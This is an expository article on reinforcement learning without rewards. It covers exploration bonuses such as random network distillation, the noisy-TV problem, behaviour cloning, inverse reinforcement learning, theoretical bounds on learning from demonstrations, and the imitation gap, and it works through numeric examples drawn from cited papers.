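# Using demonstrations to guide exploration without a reward, and when demonstrations mislead the learner

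## The problem: what to try when nobody says what counts as success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and observing what happens. Usually the agent receives a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and learns to do more of what has earned a high score. It also explores, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Without a reward, the agent needs another way to choose which actions to try. Demonstrations, which are recordings of how a person or another program behaved in the same kind of environment, can guide that choice. They can also mislead the agent, because they cover only what the demonstrator happened to do, and an agent that keeps to them may never find anything better.

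*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) gives a household example. Someone tells a robot "hand me a cup" in a room with several cups, and the robot does not know which one the person means. The robot should pick up one cup and, if that is wrong, a different one. It should not wave its arm about, lift a plate, or offer the rejected cup again.

A *state* is the situation at one moment (where the arm is, where the cups are), an *action* is a motor command, and a *policy* is the rule, usually a probability distribution over actions, by which the robot acts in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete attempt. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also includes a reward, which here might be 1 when the right cup reaches the person's hand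 and 0 otherwise. Without the reward, it is a reward-free decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states.

### Why random trial fails

Random exploration works when useful outcomes are only a few actions away. A robot moving at random may well knock over a cup, but it will not wash one, dry it and carry it to the next room. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) quantifies this problem with a grid of N by N cells. A diver starts in the top left corner and sinks one row at each step, moving left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the diver can open it only by moving right N times in a row. In each cell, the diver has two actions to choose from and does not know which one moves right.

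An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N on each attempt, so it needs 2^N attempts on average. For N = 50 that is about 1.1 quadrillion. (Osband and colleagues write "over a quintillion", which is too large by a factor of about a thousand.) An agent that remembers what the buttons do, and goes right whenever it knows how, needs at most N attempts, because on each attempt it learns the buttons in at least one more cell along the diagonal. An agent that values only the information in its next observation stays away from the chest, because each move to the right carries a small penalty and, once the agent knows the buttons in the starting cell, moving right from there brings no immediate information. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for accepting several uninformative or penalized steps to reach a place where there is something to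 learn.

The same difficulty made the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge a standard test. Its rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a player acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of that room once every few million.

### Exploration bonuses

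The common remedy is an exploration bonus, an artificial reward for reaching states that are new or poorly predicted. At step t the agent receives r_t = e_t + i_t, where e_t is the environment's own reward (always zero if there is none) and i_t is the bonus. If there are few enough states to count, i_t can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state so far. In a game that the agent sees only as images, hardly any image recurs exactly, so plain counts are useless. Designers then either estimate a "pseudo-count" from how often similar images have occurred, or base the bonus on the error of a prediction that improves with practice.

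Random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda and colleagues, is an unusually simple prediction-error bonus. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is small for familiar observations, because the predictor has trained on similar ones, and large for unfamiliar observations.

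Agents trained only on this bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. When the game's own reward was added, the average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall!, where positive rewards are even scarcer, the algorithm found none with or without the bonus.

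### Why novelty alone is a poor guide

Suppose that the room with the cups also contains a television tuned to static. Each frame is new and unpredictable, so an agent that earns its bonus from prediction errors has a strong incentive to keep watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the original artificial curiosity scheme and the first attempt to fix this problem to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

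The trap comes from treating two kinds of uncertainty as one. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) define *epistemic* uncertainty as the part that comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty as randomness in the world or the sensors, which no amount of data will remove. Uncertainty about which cup the person wants is epistemic, since one or two attempts will settle it, while uncertainty about the next frame of static is aleatoric. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore, but raw prediction error combines both kinds. Burda and colleagues point out that it also includes errors from a model too simple for its task and from training that has not converged.

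Slightly unreliable controls can distract an agent just as a television can. When Burda and colleagues replaced their bonus with the error in predicting the next screen, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge kept stepping back and forth between two rooms. They had set the game to sometimes repeat the previous button press, which made it impossible to predict at a doorway which room would appear next. The agent scored 400 on average.

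There are several repairs, each with a weakness. One is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can influence, but this fails if the agent has a remote control, because it can then influence the static. RND makes the prediction target deterministic, since the target network always gives the same output for the same image. The images themselves can still be random, however, and the predictor has had no practice on a new screen of static. Hou and colleagues develop another approach, which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, on the reasoning that static never becomes more predictable.

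Hou and colleagues compared methods on a simulated car in a valley, measuring the share of 100 regions of position and speed that the car reached. They then added a control that froze the car and showed random numbers instead of its true position and speed. Coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0% with RND, from 90.9% to 12.8% with the "only what I can influence" method, and from 76.5% to 67.0% with their own method. These are averages over five runs in a toy world. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration near noise as an open problem. However, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports a method that learns which states tend to follow one another in time, and that visited every cell of a 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region inside it.

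Even with a better filter for noise, novelty would still differ from information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play fills the display with random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. Inspection is more informative because an agent that has inspected could generate the random digits itself, while one that has played can never recover the answer, since the alarm could still ring later however long it has been silent.

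Viteri and colleagues prove that a count-based bonus, totalled over any run of 64 steps or more, is highest only for policies that skip the inspection. They also prove that two standard rewards for hard-to-predict observations favour skipping it, however much weight they give to the future. Because these results describe an agent that maximises the bonuses perfectly, better training would not fix the problem.

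Novel states may also be irrelevant to any useful task. The robot could keep finding new positions for its own elbow. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that many problems of interest have so many reachable states that covering them evenly may be infeasible, or at least extremely wasteful. Games make curiosity look more effective than it would be in such problems. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) found that agents rewarded only for curiosity learned to play many Atari games, and attributed this to designers laying out levels so that players score by reaching new territory. In some games, however, seeking novelty did not align with scoring.

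After collecting the rewards they knew how to get, RND agents tended to interact repeatedly with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because surviving such moments is rare enough to stay novel. They also seldom learned to save two keys for the last two doors of the level instead of using them on nearer doors for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus can handle local choices but not plans over long stretches of time.

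### What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

A single recording of a dive to the chest, if it includes the button presses, shows every move in a sequence that random search would need a quadrillion attempts to find. A *demonstration* here means a recorded sequence of states, and usually actions, without rewards. The *demonstrator*, or expert, may be a person or a program and need not be good at the task. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) prefer "teacher" in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, and do not require a teacher to have expert knowledge.

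There are two classic ways to learn from such recordings. *Behaviour cloning* treats them as a supervised learning problem: given the state, predict the demonstrator's action. The learner adjusts its policy π to minimise the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The method can capture things that are hard to write down, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026). The same survey warns that a low prediction error does not guarantee success in use. A cloned policy's own actions affect which states it reaches, and if the recordings do not cover those states, it has no examples of what to do there.

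*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers which reward the demonstrator was pursuing. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates this as finding a reward under which near-optimal behaviour would resemble the recordings. Unlike cloning, which needs neither a reward nor knowledge of how the environment responds, inverse reinforcement learning assumes, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes, that the learner can go back into the environment and practise on the reward it has inferred.

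The inference is also ambiguous, because infinitely many rewards may fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the recorded one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. And two different aims may call for the same actions in the recorded situations. For example, a person who always fetches the blue mug may like blue, or may be taking the nearest mug. This ambiguity is often harmless, since a learner that only needs a good policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. It matters when the situation changes, for instance if someone moves the mugs, because the two aims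 may then call for different actions.

A learner can infer from a demonstration, with some confidence, that its states are reachable and that someone chose to go there. This helps exploration a great deal, because the learner can look for the kinds of things people bother to do instead of anything new. The recording does not show why the demonstrator made that choice or what effort or risk it involved. The diver's recording shows the way to the chest, but in Osband and colleagues' version of the problem the chest may hold treasure or a bomb, and without a reward the recording does not show which. If the demonstrator knew, the dive is good evidence of treasure. However, such private knowledge can also harm an imitator that lacks it, a loss known as the imitation gap. The recording also gives no information about places the demonstrator did not go, which may be dangerous, pointless, or better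 than anything on record.

### Three settings that look alike

Researchers use "reward-free" loosely. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) applies it to learning from demonstrations, preferences or other human feedback, but the paper it cites for the term defines it much more narrowly. At least three settings need to be treated separately, because they differ in what can correct a bad demonstration.

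Some work uses *no reward at any point*. The cup-fetching robot is meant to try a range of sensible behaviours, but nothing in its training ranks them. If the recordings omit the best way to do something, no later signal will show that it is missing.

In other work, the agent explores without a reward but receives one afterwards. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting its standard form. The agent first gathers data, then is given a reward, possibly one chosen to be difficult, and must compute a near-optimal policy without further access to the environment. Preparing for every possible reward requires a number of attempts that grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of states, whereas for a single reward fixed in advance it grows only in proportion to the number of states. The agent can, however, ignore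 states that no policy could reach with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect the result. In this setting, a misleading demonstration does harm during exploration by leaving gaps in the data that become apparent only once the reward is given.

In the third setting, a *sparse reward* exists from the start, but the agent must first find it. Montezuma's Revenge and many practical tasks are like this. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse and delayed rewards among the main obstacles to reinforcement learning in the real world. A demonstration can lead the agent to its first success, and the agent can then learn from the reward. Malomgré and Simoens use this approach, giving their agent a bonus for resembling the demonstrator and letting the bonus fade over time. They rely on the environment's reward to steer the agent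 away from the demonstrator's mistakes.

A demonstration is suboptimal if it is worse than an available alternative, and judging that requires a measure of success. When Burda and colleagues ran agents without the game's reward, they still judged the agents by score and by rooms found, neither of which the agents were trying to maximise. Malomgré and Simoens could deliberately pick a very poor demonstrator for one of their simulated bodies because the simulator scores how well each body moves. For the same reason, many studies of misleading demonstrations use tasks that do have a reward, including studies of *anchoring*, a learner's tendency to stay near demonstrated behaviour. We can only infer that their findings apply without a reward. If demonstrations hold a learner back even when a reward could correct it, they will probably also do so when there is none.

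The evidence comes from several kinds of sources. Mathematical proofs give exact statements about how much demonstrations can help or hurt, mostly for environments far simpler than a kitchen. Simulated games and robot bodies allow thousands of repetitions and a score hidden from the learner, so they provide most of the evidence about cause. Experiments on physical robots are fewer and smaller, but they include real noise and irrelevant detail. Language models are a newer source. Their developers commonly train them first on example answers and then by reinforcement, and can compare how different examples affect the later stage. Finally, published records of very large systems describe what happened at a scale that no academic group could repeat, but they seldom include the comparison run that would show why.

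## What theory proves about the value of demonstrations for exploration

A learner can copy a demonstrator without being given a reward, and if it copied the behaviour exactly, it would earn as much as the demonstrator under any reward chosen later. Theorists have worked out how closely a learner can copy from a limited number of demonstrations, and how much those demonstrations can reduce the exploration it needs.

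### The limit of copying

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, study environments with S states and episodes of H steps, and a learner with N recorded episodes. They prove that if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, a cloned policy's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most SH²/N, up to a constant factor. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the bound gains a factor of log N. No other method can guarantee a shortfall of smaller order than SH²/N, because for every learner there is some environment in which the shortfall is that large.

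The S/N part of the formula comes from rare states. If the demonstrator is in a certain state at a certain step in a share p of episodes, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. Most of the loss comes from states with p near 1/N, because more common states are almost always recorded and much rarer ones are rarely reached. Summed over all S states, the chance of meeting an unrecorded state at any given step is at most about S/N. This can happen at any of the H steps, and a learner that goes wrong early may lose nearly H steps of reward, which gives the factor H².

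In a state missing from the demonstrations, the learner has no example to copy, and because it has never visited that state, it doesn't know where any action leads. It has to guess, and the proof uses an environment in which wrong guesses compound.

Some methods let the learner act and ask, in each state it reaches, what the demonstrator would do. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this does not help in the worst case, because the same lower bound applies to a learner that acts for N episodes and asks at every step. A learner that knows the probability of every transition can do better. It can copy the demonstrator in recorded states and, in the others, choose actions that keep its overall pattern of visits close to the demonstrator's. Its loss is then at most the smaller of SH^(3/2)/N and H√(S/N).

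In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 50-step episodes, where each step earns at most one point, a learner that only copies needs about 500,000 recordings to come within half a point of the demonstrator, ignoring constant factors. If it also has an exact model of the environment, it needs about 71,000. Exploration can provide an approximate model, so it can be useful even when the only goal is to copy the demonstrator.

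All these bounds compare the learner with the demonstrator, not with the best possible policy. If the demonstrator always takes the long way round the table, more recordings bring the learner closer to doing the same. Separate proofs, for robots and for language models, address action coverage, which is whether a cloned policy still tries other actions often enough to discover the short way.

### Exploring from scratch

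A learner without demonstrations can pursue a more ambitious goal, a near-optimal policy for any reward specified later, but this takes more exploration. In Jin and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, the agent takes each state and step in turn, assigns a reward of one to reaching that state at that step, and runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then runs policies picked at random from those it found and uses the resulting data to estimate the transition probabilities. The same estimates can be used to plan for any number of rewards.

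Without a reward, coming within ε of the best policy takes at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions. The algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. With a reward fixed in advance, learning takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. In the 100-state example, with ε at half a point, the lower bound without a reward is about 400 million episodes, compared with about 4 million episodes when the reward is given.

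Intuitively, the extra factor of S comes from not knowing the reward in advance. With a known reward, the agent needs to estimate only one number for each action, the average value of where it leads. If any reward may follow, the agent must learn the whole distribution over S possible next states, since the reward may depend on any part of it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) surveys later algorithms that reduced the dependence on episode length but kept S². It also describes a variant in which the eventual reward comes from a list of M candidates, so the number of samples needed grows with S·log M instead of S². Demonstrations might supply such a list, because they suggest which aims people have. Most of the reduction would come from having a list, however long, since cutting it from a million candidates to a thousand only halves log M.

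### Adding exploration to existing data

The result closest to the reward-free question is in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023). The learner starts with recorded episodes of states and actions, explores further, and sees the reward only after it has finished exploring. The recordings don't have to come from an expert.

The analysis depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy for the eventual reward. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is how often the best policy uses the pair divided by how often it appears in the recordings. The largest ratio, C\*, measures the mismatch. If the best policy ever uses a pair that the recordings lack, C\* is infinite, and guarantees for learning from recordings alone no longer hold. Li and colleagues therefore allow the recordings to miss a share σ of the best policy's steps and define C\*(σ) as the largest ratio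 over the rest. Suppose the best policy spends 80% of its steps on pairs that appear in the recordings at least half as often as the policy uses them, and 20% on pairs that never appear. Then C\* is infinite, but C\*(0.2) is at most 2.

The algorithm has three stages:

1. The learner makes rough estimates of which states and actions each possible policy would visit, and of what the recordings cover.
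2. It explores with two policies. One imitates the recordings, to gather more data of the same kind, and the other heads for places that the recordings cover poorly.
3. Once the reward arrives, the learner computes a policy from all the data, using a cautious method that distrusts actions it has seldom seen.

According to Li and colleagues, new exploration may need to grow only in proportion to σ. Exploring from scratch corresponds to σ = 1, so recordings that cover 80% of the best policy's steps could reduce exploration by roughly four fifths.

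The theorem assumes a finite set of states and recordings drawn independently from the same environment. A larger limitation is that σ depends on the reward, which the learner does not know while it explores. If the recordings show people washing cups, σ may be small when the eventual task is to wash cups faster, but it may be close to 1 when the task is to stack chairs, and then the recordings barely reduce the exploration needed. Because the learner cannot tell which case applies, it has good reason to keep visiting places that the demonstrators avoided.

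### Starting from the demonstrator's states

Recordings can also supply starting points. For example, a maze shaped like a tree might have 20 forks between the entrance and any exit. At each fork the learner presses one of two buttons, and which button leads to which branch varies from fork to fork. One of the 2^20 exits, a little over a million, holds a chest. With no information about where the chest is, the learner needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find it. Bounds that grow with the number of states are of little use here, because the tree has about two million states.

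Now suppose the learner has a film of someone reaching the chest, which shows the forks but not the buttons pressed, and an experimenter can place the learner at any fork in the film. If it starts at the last fork, it needs at most two attempts to find the button that leads to the chest. The experimenter then moves it back one fork, where it again needs at most two attempts because it already knows the rest of the way. After at most 40 attempts, it can walk from the entrance to the chest. With A buttons and H forks, this method takes at most A·H attempts, compared with on the order of A^H without the film and the resets.

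Some of this saving comes from the film itself. A learner that recognised each fork could start again from the entrance whenever it left the filmed path, and would fail at most 20 times. Restarts are more valuable when the learner can judge only the outcome and cannot tell halfway whether it is on course. That outcome can be reaching the last state in the film rather than receiving a reward, but then the learner only recovers what the demonstrator did.

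To find a better chest, the learner needs a reward, either during the search or afterwards. Restarting from filmed states helps only if the chest is near the filmed path. If the route to the chest leaves that path at the sixteenth fork, a learner placed there has 32 exits to search. But if the route leaves at the first fork, the learner must search half the tree, and starting from a later state in the film doesn't help.

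Restarts also require a way to put the environment into a chosen state, including everything the recording does not show, such as how fast an arm was moving or what was in a closed cupboard. A simulator can save and reload such states, but with a physical robot, a person has to put every object back. If the environment is deterministic and the recording includes the actions, replaying them from the beginning reaches the same state, but in a noisy environment the replay drifts away from the recording.

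### Reading a demonstrator's choices as evidence

The theorems so far apply to learners that gather data without a reward. In the next three lines of work, learners see rewards as they act, so the measured gains don't show how much demonstrations help reward-free exploration. These results are still relevant because they show how much a learner can infer just from the fact that someone chose an action.

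Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, study the simplest case, a *multi-armed bandit*. The learner repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and each arm gives a noisy reward around a fixed, unknown average. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. They start from *Thompson sampling*, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over what the averages might be. In each round it draws one set of averages at random from that distribution, picks the arm with the highest average in that set, and updates the distribution with the reward it receives.

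The model describes a demonstrator's competence with two numbers. *Knowledgeability*, λ, sets how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. For each arm, the demonstrator's estimate of the average reward is the true average plus a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. *Deliberateness*, β, sets how consistently the demonstrator acts on those estimates, choosing each arm with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated average). With β = 0 the choices are random, and with a very large β the demonstrator almost always picks the arm with the highest estimate.

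The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by the probability that a demonstrator of this competence would have made the recorded choices in that world, and by the probability of the recorded rewards.

A small example shows how much the learner can infer from the choices alone. Of ten cups on a table, one is right and worth 1, and the others are worth 0. The demonstrator knows which cup is right and chooses cup A in both recordings. These two choices are e^(2β) times as probable if A is right as they are if any other particular cup is right.

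| Deliberateness β | Learner's belief that A is right | Expected wrong cups before the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 45% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.13 |

The last column assumes that the learner uses Thompson sampling and finds out at once whether each cup was right. If feedback is noisy, the learner takes longer to recover from misplaced trust. Suppose it assumes β = 3 but A is wrong, and each reward carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It starts with odds of about 403 to 1 for A against any other single cup. Each try of A lowers the natural log of these odds by 0.5 on average, so the odds take about 12 tries to become even. A learner that had assumed β = 1 would need about 4.

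Without any feedback, the belief shown in the table would still form, because it comes entirely from the choices. But nothing would correct it, so the robot would keep offering cup A 98% of the time, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Hao and colleagues also prove a bound on regret. The usual bound for Thompson sampling over T rounds is √(T·K·log K), where K is the number of arms. Theirs in effect replaces K with the size of a shortlist that probably contains the best arm, and adds a penalty for the chance that it does not. In their main theorem, the shortlist is the set of arms that the demonstrator chose at least once. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, the usual bound is about 2,150. A shortlist of three arms that certainly includes the best one lowers it to about 180. A 1% chance that the best arm is missing raises it to about 800, with most of that total coming from the penalty.

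The shortlist shrinks and becomes more reliable as competence grows, and for a nearly perfect demonstrator the bound no longer grows with √T. However, the bound contains a term that increases exponentially with β/λ, the ratio of deliberateness to knowledge, so it becomes worthless for a demonstrator who acts firmly on poor information.

In simulations with 5 arms, 10 demonstrations and 1,000 rounds, a learner that used the recorded rewards but treated the choices as random did only slightly better than one without demonstrations. A learner that modelled the demonstrator's competence had much lower regret, and its advantage grew with β and shrank as the demonstrator's knowledge got worse. When the true β was 10, it stayed ahead even if it assumed a value anywhere between 1 and 20. The learner can estimate β from the recordings, but it cannot reliably estimate λ from a single environment, which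 gives it only one example of how far the demonstrator's beliefs are from the truth.

### From single choices to long tasks

*Informed Posterior Sampling* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to tasks in which actions have delayed effects. The demonstrator prefers actions with high long-run value, again with deliberateness β. The learner keeps a distribution over possible environments. It draws an environment from this distribution, works out the best policy for it, follows that policy for a while, and then updates the distribution.

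Over T steps, the learner's regret grows at most in proportion to √(εT), ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, where ε is the probability that the first policy the learner draws is not the optimal one. If the demonstrator is sufficiently deliberate, ε falls exponentially with the length of the recording. The proof assumes that the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also relies on the demonstrator making mistakes, because a demonstrator who occasionally takes every action will eventually visit every state and show the learner what to do there. When the demonstrator is very deliberate (large β), these mistakes become rare and the guaranteed rate at which ε falls approaches zero.

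Exact updating is impractical, so Tang and colleagues built an approximation for their experiments. It repeatedly fits action values to randomly perturbed data. One part of its objective makes the values consistent with the observed rewards, and another makes the recorded choices probable. In their *RiverSwim* tests, a swimmer moves along a chain of states. One end gives a reward of 0.05 per step and is easy to reach, while the other gives 0.999 and takes sustained effort. *ClusterRing* arranges groups of ten states in a ring, with small rewards along the way and a large one that the learner finds only by going deep into the ring. *Grid4Room* is a small map of four connected rooms.

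The table gives regret after 100,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs. The numbers after RiverSwim are state counts, and the number after ClusterRing is a group count. The first three results columns use the same basic algorithm. The last column uses a different one, IMED-RL, which received the same recordings but no model of the demonstrator.

| Environment | No demonstrations | Recordings as ordinary data | Competence modelled | IMED-RL, recordings as ordinary data |
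|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim-25 | 38,600 | 33,500 | 108 | 314 |
| RiverSwim-50 | 38,600 | 38,700 | 137 | 1,100 |
| RiverSwim-100 | 38,500 | 38,600 | 202 | 4,600 |
| ClusterRing-10 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 213 | 2,000 |
| Grid4Room | 6,300 | 3,200 | 161 | 70 |

On RiverSwim-25 the recordings contained only 250 steps. Used as ordinary data, they barely helped the basic algorithm, but once it took into account that the demonstrator had chosen those actions for a reason, regret fell from about 33,500 to 108. This is the paper's most striking result, but it partly reflects a weak baseline. IMED-RL's regret fell from 24,800 without recordings to 314 with them, even though it has no model of competence. Modelling the demonstrator had a clearer advantage on the longer chains and the rings, but it did worse than IMED-RL in the four rooms.

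Tang and colleagues then tested cases where their assumptions fail. They used demonstrators who had mistaken beliefs, who were careful in some states and careless in others, or who acted at random a fifth of the time, while the learner still assumed a single value of β. With four such demonstrators and one mixture, in three environments, modelling competence beat treating the recordings as ordinary data in all 15 comparisons and beat IMED-RL in 9. But on RiverSwim-50, regret rose from 137 when the assumptions held to between about 1,800 and 9,000 when they didn't, with wide variation between runs. Some of that rise may come from worse demonstrators rather than the wrong model.

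The benefit disappeared in one further test, in which the learner received steps drawn at random from the pooled recordings of three flawed demonstrators. Its regret on RiverSwim-50 was 38,532, compared with 38,538 when it treated the steps as ordinary data. IMED-RL's regret on the same data was 1,171. But when the learner received the opening third of its data from each demonstrator in turn, its regret was 5,051 and IMED-RL's was 37,837. A plausible reason is that random steps from a long recording come mostly from where the demonstrators spent most of their time. Those steps show that the large reward exists but contain little about how to swim to it, which the opening steps do show.

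A demonstration that is too short can be worse than none. On RiverSwim-50, regret was 42,813 with 100 recorded steps and 38,558 without demonstrations, although the settings of the two experiments differed slightly. With 300 recorded steps, regret was 206. The 100-step recording probably ended before the swimmer reached the far end, so the learner copied the swimmer in leaving the small reward but never reached the large one.

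### Demonstrators who face different conditions

Everything so far treats the recordings as attempts at one task, but each demonstrator may have been responding to something the recording leaves out, as when a teacher adapts to how a particular student learns. Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, propose a method for such cases called ExPerior, short for "experts as priors". The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards or labels for the hidden condition. The learner then faces a new case, whose condition is also hidden, and observes rewards as it acts.

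ExPerior uses the recordings to estimate how common each hidden condition is, and takes that estimate as its starting belief about the new case. Suppose there are ten cups, and of 1,000 recorded guests, 900 received the blue one and 100 received the red one. A waiter who trusts these proportions and uses Thompson sampling will offer a new guest 0.18 wrong cups on average, compared with 4.5 without the recordings. If the 1,000 choices had been spread evenly over all ten cups, the recordings would not help.

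Many distributions of hidden conditions may fit the same demonstrations. If the designer knows the distribution's general shape, ExPerior fits a distribution of that shape to the data. Otherwise, it chooses the compatible distribution that assumes the least.

Balazadeh and colleagues found that regret rose almost linearly with the *entropy* of the demonstrators' choices, which measures how evenly those choices are spread. They simulated bandits with 10 arms, 1,000 demonstrations and 1,500 rounds. ExPerior's average regret was 0.7 when the best arm was nearly always the same, 6.8 in intermediate cases, and 24.5 when it varied widely. A learner that knew the true distribution had regret of 0.9, 7.3 and 21.5, so ExPerior used almost all the useful information in the demonstrations. These figures depend on assuming the right shape for the distribution. With a badly chosen shape, regret in the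 easiest case was 547, compared with 11.6 for the least committal distribution.

ExPerior also works on longer tasks. Balazadeh and colleagues used a 30-by-30 version of the diver's grid and varied the column of the chest from one task to the next. ExPerior earned more than a learner without demonstrations in every version, but its lead narrowed as the chest's possible positions spread across the grid. In a second test, the learner crossed a frozen lake with a patch of thin ice that only the demonstrators could see. With nine possible positions for the ice and moderately competent demonstrators, ExPerior reached the best possible average score of 6. With almost random demonstrators, it scored −22.6, about the same as a learner without demonstrations. A rival method, which encourages the learner to visit the recorded states by assigning them optimistic rewards, still scored 6 with those demonstrators.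 It was less dependable elsewhere, and scored −31 when the ice had only two possible positions.

ExPerior assumes the new case comes from the same population as the recorded ones and that its hidden condition stays the same while the learner tries things out. If a guest chooses at random which of two cups to want before every attempt, no method can be right more than half the time on average, however many recordings it has and however clearly the guest reacts.

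## When the expert knows something the learner does not

A waiter who knows which cup each guest wants does not need to ask. Recordings of that waiter contain no questions, so a robot that copies them does not learn to ask, even though it needs to. The resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap. ExPerior narrows this gap by learning from the rewards its own guesses receive. Without a reward, the learner lacks that feedback, and the recordings do not show what to do instead of guessing.

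*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that learns from recordings of people. People judge ripeness partly by touch, so they reach for a fruit that looks ripe and leave it on the branch if it feels hard. A robot with only cameras would do better to turn a doubtful fruit around and look at the other side, but the people in the recordings never do this because they can feel whether the fruit is ripe.

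Private knowledge does no harm if it doesn't affect the demonstrator's actions. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) states this as a sufficient condition for a zero gap: given what the learner observes, the demonstrator's action does not depend on anything else the demonstrator observes. Problems arise when two situations look identical to the learner but the demonstrator acts differently in them.

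### The tiger and the treasure

Vuorio and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle with two closed doors. One door has gold behind it, for a reward of 10, and the other has a tiger, for a penalty of 100. Both arrangements are equally likely. The agent can open a door, which ends the attempt, or listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives a hint about where the tiger is. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens and goes straight to the gold. It opens the left door in about half of the recordings and the right door in the other half.

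The learner cannot see what distinguishes the two halves, so its best prediction of the expert's action is 50-50. A perfectly trained clone therefore opens a door at random and earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45 on average, with a discount factor near 1. If hearing is perfect, an agent that listens once and then opens the safe door earns 10 − 1 = 9. More recordings do not help the clone, because in them the expert still chooses each door half the time.

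When hearing is unreliable, the agent also has to decide when to stop listening, and the expert's recordings give no information about when that should be. In Vuorio and colleagues' experiments, each hint is correct 85% of the time. An agent that opens a door after one hint then earns −7.5 on average. The agent does best if it listens until the hints for one door outnumber those for the other by three. This takes about 4.2 hints on average, leads to the gold 99.5% of the time and earns about 5.2, ignoring discounting. Stopping at a lead of two earns about 4.0, and waiting for a lead of four earns about 4.2.

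### How the loss grows with the difference in sight

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule behind the clone's behaviour. Let f(s) be what the learner observes in state s. If the learner is flexible enough and minimises the cloning error exactly, its policy for an observation o is

π(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o],

which is the average of the teacher's policies over all the states that look like o, weighted by how often each occurs in training. The proof is short. For each observation, the error is the cross-entropy between this average and the learner's policy, and it is smallest when the two are equal.

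Their lighthouse example shows how much the averaging can slow the search. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor that extends N cells in each direction, with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there in N steps. The student sees only i cells to either side but remembers everything it has seen. Its best plan is to walk one way until the end comes into view and turn back if the goal is not there, which takes 2N − i steps on average. The clone has seen the teacher go left and right equally often from the middle of the corridor, so it steps at random until an end comes into view and then heads for the goal. The random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average, and the rest of the trip averages N steps.

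| Cells the student can see (N = 10) | Best possible student, average steps | Clone, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 7 | 13 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 17 | 59 |
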